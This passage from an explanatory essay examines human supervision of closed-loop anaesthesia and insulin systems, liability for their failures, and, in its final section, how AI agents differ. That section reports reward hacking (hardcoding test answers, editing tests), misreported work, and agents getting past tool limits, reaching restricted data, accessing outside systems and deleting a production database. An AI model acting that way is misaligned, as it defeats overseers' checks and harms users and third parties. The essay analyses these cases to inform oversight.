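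The other study would have counted how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue a patient's breathing, in 7,430 patients. Two rescues would have meant failure, as would one that resulted from poor training. If the true rate was 1 in 1,000, the expected number of rescues was 7.43, and the chance of seeing no more than one was

*e*^(−7.43) × (1 + 7.43) ≈ 0.5%.

A pass would therefore have been strong evidence that rescues were rarer than 1 in 1,000. Neither study appears to have published results. The alarm study's results would have been more useful for understanding supervision, because the study would have recorded what supervisors did at each alarm.

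### A year in Seattle

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle was the first US hospital to use Sedasys routinely. From September 2014 to August 2015, its staff used the system for 2,677 colonoscopies. A specially trained nurse ran the machine on the endoscopist's instructions, a technician helped with the procedure, and an anaesthesia professional was available in the building.

Lin and colleagues report 20 cases of mildly low oxygen and 21 of low blood pressure, which staff treated with simple measures such as lifting the chin or reducing the propofol. Two patients briefly needed a mask to help them breathe. In one of these cases the endoscopist called an anaesthesiologist, but the patient recovered before the anaesthesiologist had to step in. Since no anaesthesiologist had to treat any of the 2,677 patients, the true rate of such rescues was probably below about 1 in 900.

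Patients spent 31 minutes in recovery, compared with 46 minutes for those who had midazolam and fentanyl the year before. The nurses were anxious about the system at first but became its strongest supporters. The study shows that a well-prepared team could use Sedasys on healthy patients with very little help from an anaesthetist. It cannot show that Sedasys was safer than usual sedation, because five of the researchers had been consultants to Sedasys and they had no complication data for the earlier patients.

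When Sedasys was discontinued, the hospital copied its dosing and safety rules onto ordinary programmable infusion pumps, which the nurse and endoscopist controlled. By the time Lin and colleagues wrote, the team had treated over 200 patients this way and described the experience as excellent. This suggests that training, dose limits and a dedicated nurse may have mattered as much as the machine's automatic responses. But 200 patients are far too few to show that a nurse stops the propofol as reliably as the machine did.

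### Why Sedasys failed

Johnson & Johnson announced in March 2016 that it was withdrawing Sedasys. Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* reports that only a handful of facilities had adopted the machine and that the company said it wanted to focus on products with better growth prospects. The *Case study* by NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, attributes the failure to a lack of demand, opposition from anaesthetists and the small number of permitted procedures.

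The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed Sedasys at first. It told the FDA that there was too little safety data and that the machine could not prevent or manage loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. Anaesthetists stood to lose work to the device, but the FDA had similar concerns.

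After the approval, the society's response was more mixed. According to Becker's ASC's *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System*, the society planned to discuss supervision and training with the company. Its 2013 annual meeting included a session on introducing the machine safely. An international society of anaesthetic pharmacologists developed the training course. Opposition may have delayed Sedasys and discouraged some hospitals, but it does not fully explain the poor sales.

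Light sedation was another possible obstacle. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014), in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, argue that endoscopy often needs deep sedation, which Sedasys was not allowed to provide. The Seattle results are evidence against that claim for colonoscopy in healthy patients. Endoscopists completed 98.8% of the procedures, and only four patients were markedly agitated or uncomfortable because sedation was too light. Staff there found upper endoscopy more challenging, so the objection may be stronger for that procedure.

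Cost is the most convincing explanation. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) gives the price of sedation as $150 to $200 with Sedasys and $2,000 with an anaesthetist, but a hospital could not save the whole difference. Suppose an anaesthetist costs *A* an hour, a dedicated sedation nurse costs *N*, and one anaesthetist on standby covers *k* rooms. Replacing the anaesthetist in each room then saves

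*A* − *A*/*k* − *N*

per room per hour, before the cost of the machine. With invented costs of $200 for the anaesthetist and $60 for the nurse, a hospital with seven rooms saves about $111, while a clinic with one room loses $60. The on-site rule therefore removed the saving for small clinics without an anaesthetist, where Sedasys might have been most useful.

Units that already used midazolam had no anaesthetist's fee to save, although faster recovery could still save some money. Seattle saved over $14,000 a month in recovery-room overtime. According to Lin and colleagues, the way US insurers paid for sedation often gave units that used anaesthetists a financial reason to keep them. A machine that reduces the total cost of care will not sell well if the buyer does not benefit from the saving.

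### Automation that saves no hours

AsisTIVA, the Japanese three-drug system, is also partly a response to a shortage of anaesthetists. Japan has about 11,700 anaesthetists for 2.38 million general anaesthetics a year, or roughly 200 each. Hospitals outside the cities struggle to recruit them. Nihon Kohden argued that its software would reduce anaesthetists' workload. PMDA accepted that it could help with some tasks, but judged it unlikely to shorten working hours because an anaesthetist still has to supervise.

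The trial results support that judgement. With the software, patients took 42.7 minutes from the start of anaesthesia to the first incision and woke 9.4 minutes after the propofol stopped. Without it, these times were 44.0 and 8.4 minutes. The anaesthetist was therefore needed for about as long in both groups.

Automation can make supervision easier without reducing the time it takes. To save specialists' time, a hospital would have to let one specialist supervise several patients or let someone less specialised take over. Sedasys combined both approaches, with nurses at the bedside and a shared anaesthetist in the building. This is harder with general anaesthesia, because the patient is unconscious and often paralysed, and problems could occur in two rooms at once.

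Diabetes clinics must also decide who should support people using insulin loops. One doctor interviewed by Farrington and colleagues hoped the systems would let a wider range of clinicians manage pump treatment. But of the 27 clinicians who discussed workload, 17 expected only negative effects, mostly because staff and users would need training, and 3 expected only positive ones. These were forecasts, and experience may since have changed the clinicians' views.

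### Do supervisors keep the skill to take over?

A nurse running Sedasys may never have learned to manage a patient who stops breathing. An anaesthetist or an experienced insulin user has learned to work without the machine, but may lose that skill through lack of practice. Several clinicians in Farrington and colleagues' study worried about this. One paediatrician feared that families would "deskill themselves" and not know what to do when the loop failed. Another stressed that users still needed to know how to treat low glucose and respond to ketones, the acids that cause ketoacidosis.

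The concern is reasonable because people may need these skills suddenly, after months without using them. Someone whose pump fails on holiday has to work out doses for insulin injections, possibly while already ill. But the interviews record clinicians' fears, and the researchers did not test whether users had lost any skill. Researchers could test this fairly by having people manage a simulated pump failure before they start on a loop and again a year or two later.

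There also appears to be no published measurement of skill loss in anaesthetists who use closed loops. It may be too early for one, because AsisTIVA is not yet widely used and anaesthetists presumably still get plenty of practice dosing by hand. Trainees could be a bigger concern if automatic control ever becomes the norm, because some might never become fluent at manual dosing.

### Endoscopists after routine use of AI

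The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the software came into routine use.

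Before the software arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards the figure was 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjustment for other factors, with an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

This is a large drop in a measure that matters to patients, but the study was not randomised and had no comparison group that never used AI. Differences in patients or season could explain some of the fall. Once AI was available, doctors may also have chosen different kinds of cases to do without it. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill built over years, so a change in habits seems more likely than a loss of ability. For example, endoscopists used to the software's markers may have searched the screen less actively when there were none.

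van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. That could be a good exchange while the software works, but it is still a problem when the software fails. In a letter published alongside theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, which fits the idea of a less active search.

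Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that clinical trials should test the effect. They also pointed out that deskilling could make AI look better than it is. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 28% of patients before they ever use AI, in 30% with it, and in 22% when they later work without it. A trial that began after they were used to AI would show a benefit of eight percentage points, although they had improved on their original performance by only two. The same bias could affect later trials of closed-loop anaesthesia if the anaesthetists in the manual group were out of practice.

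A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
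|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6 endoscopists) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7 endoscopists) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after AI use compared with before it was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a drop as large as the Polish one, but not a smaller loss. The AI helped the inexperienced group while it was on. After adjustment, their later results did not differ significantly from their first ones, though ordinary learning over nearly a year and a half could have hidden some loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

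The Norwegian study is somewhat stronger because its comparison was planned in advance and it followed the same doctors through all three phases. But it had no group that never used AI, and it counted polyps instead of confirmed adenomas. The two studies leave it uncertain whether a few months of AI use makes endoscopists worse, and neither tested what happens after years of use.

They are also an imperfect guide to closed-loop drug delivery. An endoscopist using AI still steers the instrument and looks at every image, whereas an anaesthetist using a loop may not adjust a dose for hours. The anaesthetist therefore gets less practice and could be at greater risk of losing skill. The Polish researchers cite a closer parallel in aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying.

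### Keeping in practice

Takeovers are too rare to maintain anyone's skills, and they would become rarer as controllers improved. An anaesthetist who gives 200 anaesthetics a year, all with closed-loop control, would take over about once a year if 1 case in 200 needed it, and about once every five years if 1 in 1,000 did.

van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. These records would show whether skills were fading before an emergency did. Routine work is the more realistic practice, but it means giving some patients the less precise treatment on purpose. That seems acceptable for an anaesthetist dosing a healthy patient by hand, since manual control is still normal care. It is harder to justify in colonoscopy if the software finds growths that the doctor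 would miss. Simulation avoids this problem and can include rare failures, but nobody has yet shown how much of it a supervisor needs.

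## Who answers when a supervised system harms a patient?

Several parties can answer for the same injury: the maker for a defective product, the clinician for careless supervision, and the hospital for its staff and equipment. Patients who supervise their own insulin loop may receive less compensation if their own mistakes contributed to the injury. Courts have rarely ruled on automated drug delivery, so most of the answer has to come from regulators' rules and general personal injury law.

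| | Before use | During use | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maker** | Design, test, warn, provide training | Monitor reports, correct faults | Investigate, report to the regulator |
| **Clinician** | Choose suitable patients, check the equipment | Stay, watch, take over | Treat the patient, record what happened |
| **Hospital** | Train staff, maintain equipment | Provide enough staff | Keep the device and its logs, report |
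| **Insulin user** | Learn the system, keep backup insulin | Answer alarms, check doubtful readings | Tell the maker and the clinic |

### What regulators expect of the supervisor

Japan's approval of AsisTIVA makes the manufacturer, Nihon Kohden, partly responsible for the competence of the anaesthetists who supervise it. PMDA requires the company to take measures to ensure that only anaesthetists with enough knowledge and experience use the software, after training and in line with professional societies' guidelines. If a hospital let an untrained doctor use it, both the hospital and the company might therefore have to explain why.

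Nihon Kohden listed four problems that could require a takeover: lost data from the patient monitor, lost data from the pumps, a software or computer malfunction, and a pump or monitor that stops working. Each of these should produce an alarm or a message. The list does not include a BIS reading that is wrong but looks valid. PMDA's broader requirement covers this case, because the anaesthetist must recognise when automatic control cannot manage the patient, but it leaves the anaesthetist to judge when that point has come. The anaesthetist therefore has the least guidance on the failures that are hardest to notice.

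The anaesthetist is also responsible for some questions that the trial did not answer. When PMDA asked how other drugs might affect the BIS and therefore the dosing, Nihon Kohden argued that the feedback would correct for them. The agency accepted that the immediate risk was low but found no clinical evidence on the question. It told the company to warn users about the lack of evidence, and left users to check for possible interactions and watch the patient carefully.

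The follow-up survey covers only 150 patients at two hospitals, half of them in ASA class 3, a group the trial hardly included. The company based this size on the trial, in which 3 of 60 patients (5%) had an adverse event that the software might have caused. At that rate, about 60 patients give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such event, and the company raised the number to 75 in each half to allow for dropouts. But a problem that affects 1 patient in 1,000 would have an 86% chance of not appearing in any of the 150. The company plans to record adverse events and malfunctions but not how often anaesthetists take over, so the survey may reveal little about whether they can do what the approval requires of them.

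Professional rules add a duty to be present. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' monitoring standards require qualified anaesthesia personnel to be in the room throughout every general anaesthetic, with a narrow exception for hazards such as radiation. The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists' guidelines require the responsible doctor to be present and watch the patient continuously. These rules predate closed loops and make no exception for them. Presence is easy to enforce because colleagues can see whether the anaesthetist has left, but attention is much harder to check, as the studies of reading in the operating theatre suggest.

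### What regulators expect of the maker

In the US, the FDA asks the maker to prove that supervision works. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers loops that control anaesthetics, insulin, blood pressure, oxygen and body temperature. If the maker instructs users to recognise a dangerous situation and step in, it should submit test results showing that "reliance on user intervention constitutes an adequate risk control measure". The people tested should have had the same training as real users.

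The FDA also names four ways automation can weaken a supervisor: complacency, automation bias (believing the machine without checking), loss of awareness of the situation, and loss of skill. It recommends letting trainees experience these problems in practice sessions, along with failures of the automation and its alarms. It also recommends that makers allow for the user's reaction time in any fallback mode that needs a human response, and that the device warn the user before it reaches its limits, for example when a pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target.

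In one of the FDA's examples, a well-functioning loop can hide slow bleeding. The bleeding would normally set off a low blood pressure alarm, but if the loop keeps the pressure normal by giving more and more vasopressor, that alarm may never sound. The agency therefore wants the display to show how much drug the patient has received, with alarms for the amount given where necessary.

It also recommends that the device log mode changes, user inputs and the number of times clinicians intervene. These records would help settle who was responsible after an accident, since they could show whether the anaesthetist ignored a warning or never received one. But the guidance is not binding, and makers can propose other ways of showing that a device is safe.

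IEC 60601-1-10, a standard by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2020), sets many of the technical requirements for analysing, designing and testing controllers that respond to a measurement from the patient. It covers usability, alarms, logging, fallback modes and disturbances, and applies to simple controllers as well as neural networks. In the introduction, the IEC warns that classical methods of software validation can be insufficient for these devices. The standard is aimed at makers and does not specify how much of the blame for an accident belongs to a clinician, but a court could still treat a maker's failure to follow it as evidence of carelessness.

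### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU has written human oversight into law, but the rule does not yet apply to medical devices. Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the system, those people must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and detect when it is behaving abnormally
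- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

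The first substantive amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the new start date for AI in products such as medical devices, a year later than before. The duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, from 2 December 2027. Systems already on sale by the relevant date are generally exempt from the duties until their makers change the design significantly, though special rules apply to public authorities.

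Some loops will not count as AI under the Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce their output. Its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The Act would probably cover a controller that learned its dosing from patient data, but not the phenylephrine formula from Hong Kong. EU medical device law covers both, and already puts closed-loop systems in its highest risk class.

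Article 14 describes what the supervisor must be able to do, but it sets no standard for how well they must do it. A stop button satisfies part of the article even if the supervisor would usually press it too late. The FDA's request for test results is more demanding on this point, although it has less legal force.

### One injury, four defendants

A hypothetical American case shows how the law might divide responsibility. A closed-loop system is giving a patient propofol during abdominal surgery. At 10:00 the BIS sensor starts to read too high, so the controller gives more propofol and the patient's blood pressure falls. An alarm sounds at 10:04. The anaesthetist, who is busy with a blood transfusion and has heard several false alarms that morning, does not respond until 10:12. The patient suffers brain damage, and a jury values the harm at $1 million.

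**The sensor's maker** is liable if this particular sensor left the factory with a fault. In most states the patient doesn't have to show that the company was careless. The rationale for this rule, called strict product liability, is that the company can spread the cost of rare defects over all its sales.

**The loop's maker** may be liable for a defective design. In many states the patient has to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as one that never raises the propofol while blood pressure is falling, would have reduced the danger. The maker might reply that this rule would sometimes let patients wake up. It might also blame whoever missed the alarm, but another person's mistake does not usually excuse a maker who could have foreseen it. The FDA lists complacency among the hazards that makers should plan for, so the maker would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen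 this mistake.

The patient could also argue that the company gave inadequate warnings. Under the *learned-intermediary rule*, which most states apply, the maker of a prescription drug or device has to warn the doctor, not the patient. That makes sense here, since an unconscious patient could not act on a warning. If the manual clearly explained that the BIS can read falsely high, this claim would probably fail, and the warning would become evidence against the anaesthetist. The rule does not protect a company from claims about faulty manufacture.

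**The anaesthetist** is liable for negligence if a reasonably careful colleague would have responded sooner and the delay caused the harm. If the injury took ten minutes of low blood pressure to develop, a response at 10:05 would have prevented it. If it was already complete at 10:04, the anaesthetist may have been careless but did not cause it. A court would also ask whether the transfusion was urgent enough to justify the delay.

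**The hospital** is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be liable for its own, for instance if it provided no training on the closed-loop system or ignored complaints about false alarms.

Even if the jury assigns 50% of the responsibility to the loop's maker, 30% to the anaesthetist and 20% to the hospital, the maker might pay nothing. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the design or labelling of a device that has been through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, unless the maker broke the FDA's requirements. GE's End-tidal Control and Sedasys both went through this review. The maker's $500,000 share would then fall on the anaesthetist and the hospital or go unpaid, depending on the state. Stricter review before a device goes on sale can therefore leave the supervisor liable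 for more of the damages after an accident.

Some countries, including New Zealand and Sweden, have schemes that compensate patients for many treatment injuries without requiring proof of negligence. A patient there may never need to prove whether the sensor or the anaesthetist was at fault, though someone still has to find out to prevent further injuries.

### When the patient is the supervisor

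If the same thing happens with an insulin loop, the person who missed the alarm is also the person who was hurt. American courts often reduce the damages by the user's share of the fault, under rules that vary by state. The table shows what a user could recover in a negligence claim worth $1 million.

| Rule in the state | User 40% at fault | User 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Damages fall in proportion | $600,000 | $400,000 |
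| Same, but nothing if the user is mostly at fault | $600,000 | $0 |
| Nothing if the user is at fault at all | $0 | $0 |

Only a few states still use the last rule. A jury might find no fault in someone who slept through a single alarm, but might blame someone who had silenced the same alarm all week. Alarm fatigue makes silencing predictable, which is a good argument for assigning more of the fault to the maker.

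The learned-intermediary rule also fits insulin loops badly. A doctor prescribes the system, but the user runs it every day and gets updates and safety notices straight from the company. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, says that manufacturers should warn patients directly when they have reason to know that clinicians will not be in a position to reduce the risk. For example, the prescribing doctor is not there to respond when a fault appears at 3 a.m.

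The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats a supervising clinician's mistake differently from a supervising patient's. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the maker's liability to the victim is not reduced, so an anaesthetist's missed alarm would not reduce what the patient can claim from the maker. If the injured person's own fault contributed, a court may reduce or remove the maker's liability, so an insulin user who misses the same kind of alarm could recover less.

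In other respects the directive helps patients. It treats software as a product, and a maker can be liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the patient shows that this was likely but the case is too technically complex for the patient to prove. According to the directive's preamble, a warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a company could not defend a dangerous controller just by telling users to watch it.

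Product liability law does not cover every such system. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably includes volunteer-built insulin loops. Japan's Product Liability Act applies only to physical goods, and AsisTIVA is software, so a patient harmed by its dosing rules would probably have to prove that the company was negligent.

Lawsuits have so far done little to clarify a supervisor's legal duties. Medtronic has told investors about a series of suits, beginning around the start of 2021, over its MiniMed 600 series pumps, which include the 670G. Users allege that they were injured because a defective plastic ring failed to hold the insulin cartridge in place. The dispute is about a mechanical part that could fail on any pump, not the controller or the user's supervision of it. Companies often settle such claims on confidential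 terms. No published judgment appears to address how closely a user must watch an automated insulin pump.

### Does the supervisor take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks that people who supervise machines often take the blame for failures they could barely control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the technology's reputation instead of a person.

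A main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. As the plane's angle became extreme, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose brought the readings back into range and set the warning off again. French investigators named several causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

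Elish also points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is officially at fault. The same problem could arise in automated drug delivery if regulators treated an alarm as proof that the machine had worked correctly.

Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Uber settled with relatives within days. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, but they did charge the safety driver supervising the car, who had been looking down and who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

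Elish's argument concerns public perceptions of blame more than legal liability. It rests on a few famous accidents, so it shows that supervisors can be blamed unfairly but not how often this happens. In a medical counterexample from the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the operator that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish suggests that the operators escaped blame because they had no way to see the malfunction and because the overdoses had been investigated for months before the story became public.

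The insulin recalls resemble the Therac-25 case more than the plane crash, because the FDA attributed the injuries to the pumps and sensors in its notices. But a recall usually follows many reports. Without the device's logs, an anaesthetist with only one injured patient and no visible fault in the machine may be unable to prove that the sensor misread.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

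The legal scholar Ben Green raises a different concern, that a promise of human supervision can help a bad system win approval. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Few cited evidence that people could do what the policy required, and the evidence Green reviewed mostly suggests that they cannot. People defer to algorithms too often, their overrides tend to make decisions worse, and training reduces the problem without removing it.

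A facial recognition system matched the wrong man, which led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system bear more responsibility than the detectives who ran it, and that adding human review could not have made it acceptable.

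The argument applies only partly to drug delivery. The studies Green cites mostly test people who receive a prediction, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and may never learn whether it was right. An anaesthetist sees the patient's blood pressure within minutes and can correct a mistake. Randomised trials also show that closed loops control their target variable well, so supervision is not simply an excuse for a system that performs badly.

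A regulator should not count supervision as a safeguard until someone has tested it. Green proposes that agencies justify in writing their use of an algorithm, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then get public approval before they start. The FDA's request for test results and the alarm study it ordered for Sedasys are versions of the first step. By contrast, the trial behind AsisTIVA's approval was not designed to test whether anaesthetists could take over.

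### The case for a named supervisor

The best reply to both critics is that someone has to be answerable, and a named, trained person who was in the room is much easier to hold to account than a chain of companies. A patient knows who the anaesthetist was. The anaesthetist can lose their licence, usually has insurance, keeps a record of the case and can be questioned about it. They can also refuse to use a machine they do not trust. Elish accepts part of this argument and thinks it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot be held accountable to society in the same way.

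Responsibility may also make people more careful, but only if being careful makes a difference. Suppose extra vigilance raises the chance of catching a fault from *q*₀ to *q*₁, and that missing the fault would cost the supervisor *L*. If they think only of their own interests, the extra effort is worth more to them than its cost *c* when a fault is present only if

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *L* > *c*.

Faults are rare, so the benefit per hour of watching is smaller still. For an audible blood pressure alarm, *q*₁ might be 95% and *q*₀ 60%, and the threat of liability could prevent harm. For a leak inside an insulin pod that gives no sign, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are almost equal. Punishing the supervisor then achieves almost nothing, however large *L* is, and may discourage people from taking the job. The maker can redesign the pod, so holding the maker liable is more useful.

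Responsibility should probably depend on what each party could have noticed and changed. An anaesthetist who leaves the room or ignores a clear alarm should answer for the resulting harm, and the device's maker should answer for harm from a failure that its alarms could not detect. Courts need the device's logs to tell these cases apart, but the company that designs them is often a defendant.

The reply is much weaker for insulin loops. The user is named and always present, but has no professional training and no licence or insurance for the role. The user is also the person harmed, so holding them responsible gives them nobody to claim against and only reduces what the maker has to pay.

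## How does a dosing controller differ from a general AI agent?

A dosing controller can only turn a measurement into a dose, whereas an AI agent can run commands, write files, fill in forms and try another route when one is blocked. A coding agent in a properly isolated test environment still meets most of the conditions that make medical supervision of dosing controllers workable, while an agent acting on live websites meets far fewer. In some ways, the isolated coding agent is easier to supervise than a dosing controller.

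For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent to fix a fault in a copy of a company's software that has no connection to customers or the internet. A traveller might ask an agent with a web browser and a saved payment card to move a flight booking to another day.

| Condition | Drug loop in surgery | Coding agent in a test environment | Agent on live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single measured target | Yes | Partly, through automated tests | Rarely |
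| Independent sensor | Mostly | Yes, if the agent can't alter the tests | Partly, and often too late |
| Hard limits on action | Yes | Yes, if the isolation is real | Weak |
| Known failure modes | Mostly | Partly | Few |
| Safe manual alternative | Yes | Yes | Usually, but not always in mid-task |
| Supervisor can do the task | Yes | Often, but much more slowly | Usually |
| Enough time to react | Usually | Yes | Often not |

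### Measuring whether the work is going well

An anaesthetist can judge a closed-loop propofol controller partly by the bispectral index (BIS). Interference can distort the BIS, but the controller can change it only by adjusting the propofol dose.

The nearest equivalent for a coding agent is the share of automated tests that its software passes, which the agent can raise in several ways. If the tests check that a function returns 12 for one input and 30 for another, the agent can correct the calculation, or it can write code that returns 12 and 30 for those two inputs and is wrong for all others. It may also be able to edit the tests. Researchers call such shortcuts *reward hacking* because they earn a good score without achieving the result that the score was supposed to measure.

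An independent measurement helps people supervise both dosing controllers and AI agents. Felippe and colleagues describe blood-pressure loops in which an arm cuff checks a continuous sensor, and a large disagreement prompts the supervisor to review the system or switch to manual control. The user of an AI agent often relies on the agent's own report of what it did. *Why do models task game*, a 2026 post mainly about the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, examines cases where such reports misrepresent the work. A programmer can check the work with a separate set of tests that the agent can neither read nor change. If the software passes 98% of the visible tests but only 60% of the hidden ones, the programmer can tell there is a problem without relying on the agent's report.

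The traveller has less information for checking the agent's work. The airline's confirmation email is independent of the agent, but it arrives after the booking has changed. No sensor measures whether the new flight is "convenient". The person harmed may also be someone else, such as a website's owner, who sees the damage but doesn't know who is supervising the agent.

### Limits that hold, and limits with a way round

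The phenylephrine controller from Hong Kong had a maximum rate, and the software had no way to give more.

An AI agent that meets a limit may find a way around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models using link-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. Claude also reached data that a website had restricted to people who had an access token or had paid a fee. In other cases, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company reports minimal real-world impact from the cases it has found. They are still a reason not to rely on a restriction on an agent as one would rely on a pump's maximum rate, unless someone has tested whether the agent can get past it.

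A test environment provides firmer limits, but only if it is actually isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. As with the swapped syringe pumps in the AsisTIVA trial, people had connected the software to the wrong thing, and it had no reliable way to detect the error.

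A coding agent without such isolation can do serious damage. In April 2026, one deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, points out that the company was using the agent on live systems rather than in a test environment. The founder says the agent tried to fix mismatched credentials and found an access token that gave it more power than the company had realised. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports this account but warns that some details come from the chatbot and may be unreliable. It adds that PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

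### Knowing how the machine can fail

Engineers can test a simple dosing controller across almost its whole range, because it has few inputs and one output. They can't do this with an agent. If an agent chooses among 50 commands at each of 20 steps, the number of possible sequences is

50²⁰ ≈ 10³⁴.

Most of these sequences would never occur, but nobody can list the dangerous ones in advance. Anthropic's categories of unintended action are useful for future testing, but they describe failures that have already happened.

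It is also harder to tell what an agent is doing at any moment. Airliners already display the autopilot's current mode, as Barshi recommends for supervised machines, and pilots still sometimes misjudge it. He gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, shot down in 1983, whose pilots had probably failed to notice that the autopilot was holding a fixed heading and had not switched to navigation mode. A general AI agent has no comparable list of modes. It can display a plan, but it can depart from it at any step.

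Felippe and colleagues warn that a dosing controller tested with one delay may become unstable when a hospital connects it to a slower monitor or pump. Similarly, an agent that has worked well for months could start to cause harm when its user gives it a new tool or wider permissions. Control engineers can measure the extra delay and calculate whether the loop will stay stable, but there is no equivalent calculation for whether an agent will stay safe once it can access someone's email.

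### Stopping the machine and finishing by hand

A programmer can nearly always stop a coding agent in a test environment without harm, because an unfinished repair to a copy of the software affects no one. Stopping drug delivery is riskier. When the Mobi pumps stopped after false alarms, users went without insulin until they responded to the alarms.

Stopping an agent on a live website is riskier halfway through a task. If the traveller stops it after it has cancelled the old flight but before it has booked a new one, they have no flight. They can finish the booking themselves, but the seat may be gone or the price may have risen.

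The supervisor also has to be able to do the work, or at least judge it. Anaesthetists routinely give by hand the drugs that a loop gives automatically. A programmer can often do a coding agent's task, but not at the agent's speed. If the agent writes 3,000 lines in ten minutes and a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, checking the work would take ten hours. In practice, the programmer has to rely on tests or read only the riskiest parts. Someone who can't program would have to ask someone else to do the task. Most people can book travel themselves, but an agent may also fill in a tax return or a legal form that its user doesn't understand.

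### The time budget

Supervision can prevent harm only if

*N* + *U* + *T* < *H*,

where *N* is the time the supervisor takes to notice the problem, *U* the time to understand it, *T* the time to take over and correct it, and *H* the time before the harm is done.

Felippe and colleagues report delays that illustrate the sum for blood pressure. An anaesthetist who sees the pressure fall should usually give the controller 10 to 30 seconds to correct it if an arterial line measures the pressure, or 2 to 4 minutes if an arm cuff does. The table uses the longer delay in each case, then adds clinicians' usual response time and the time an injection of phenylephrine takes to act.

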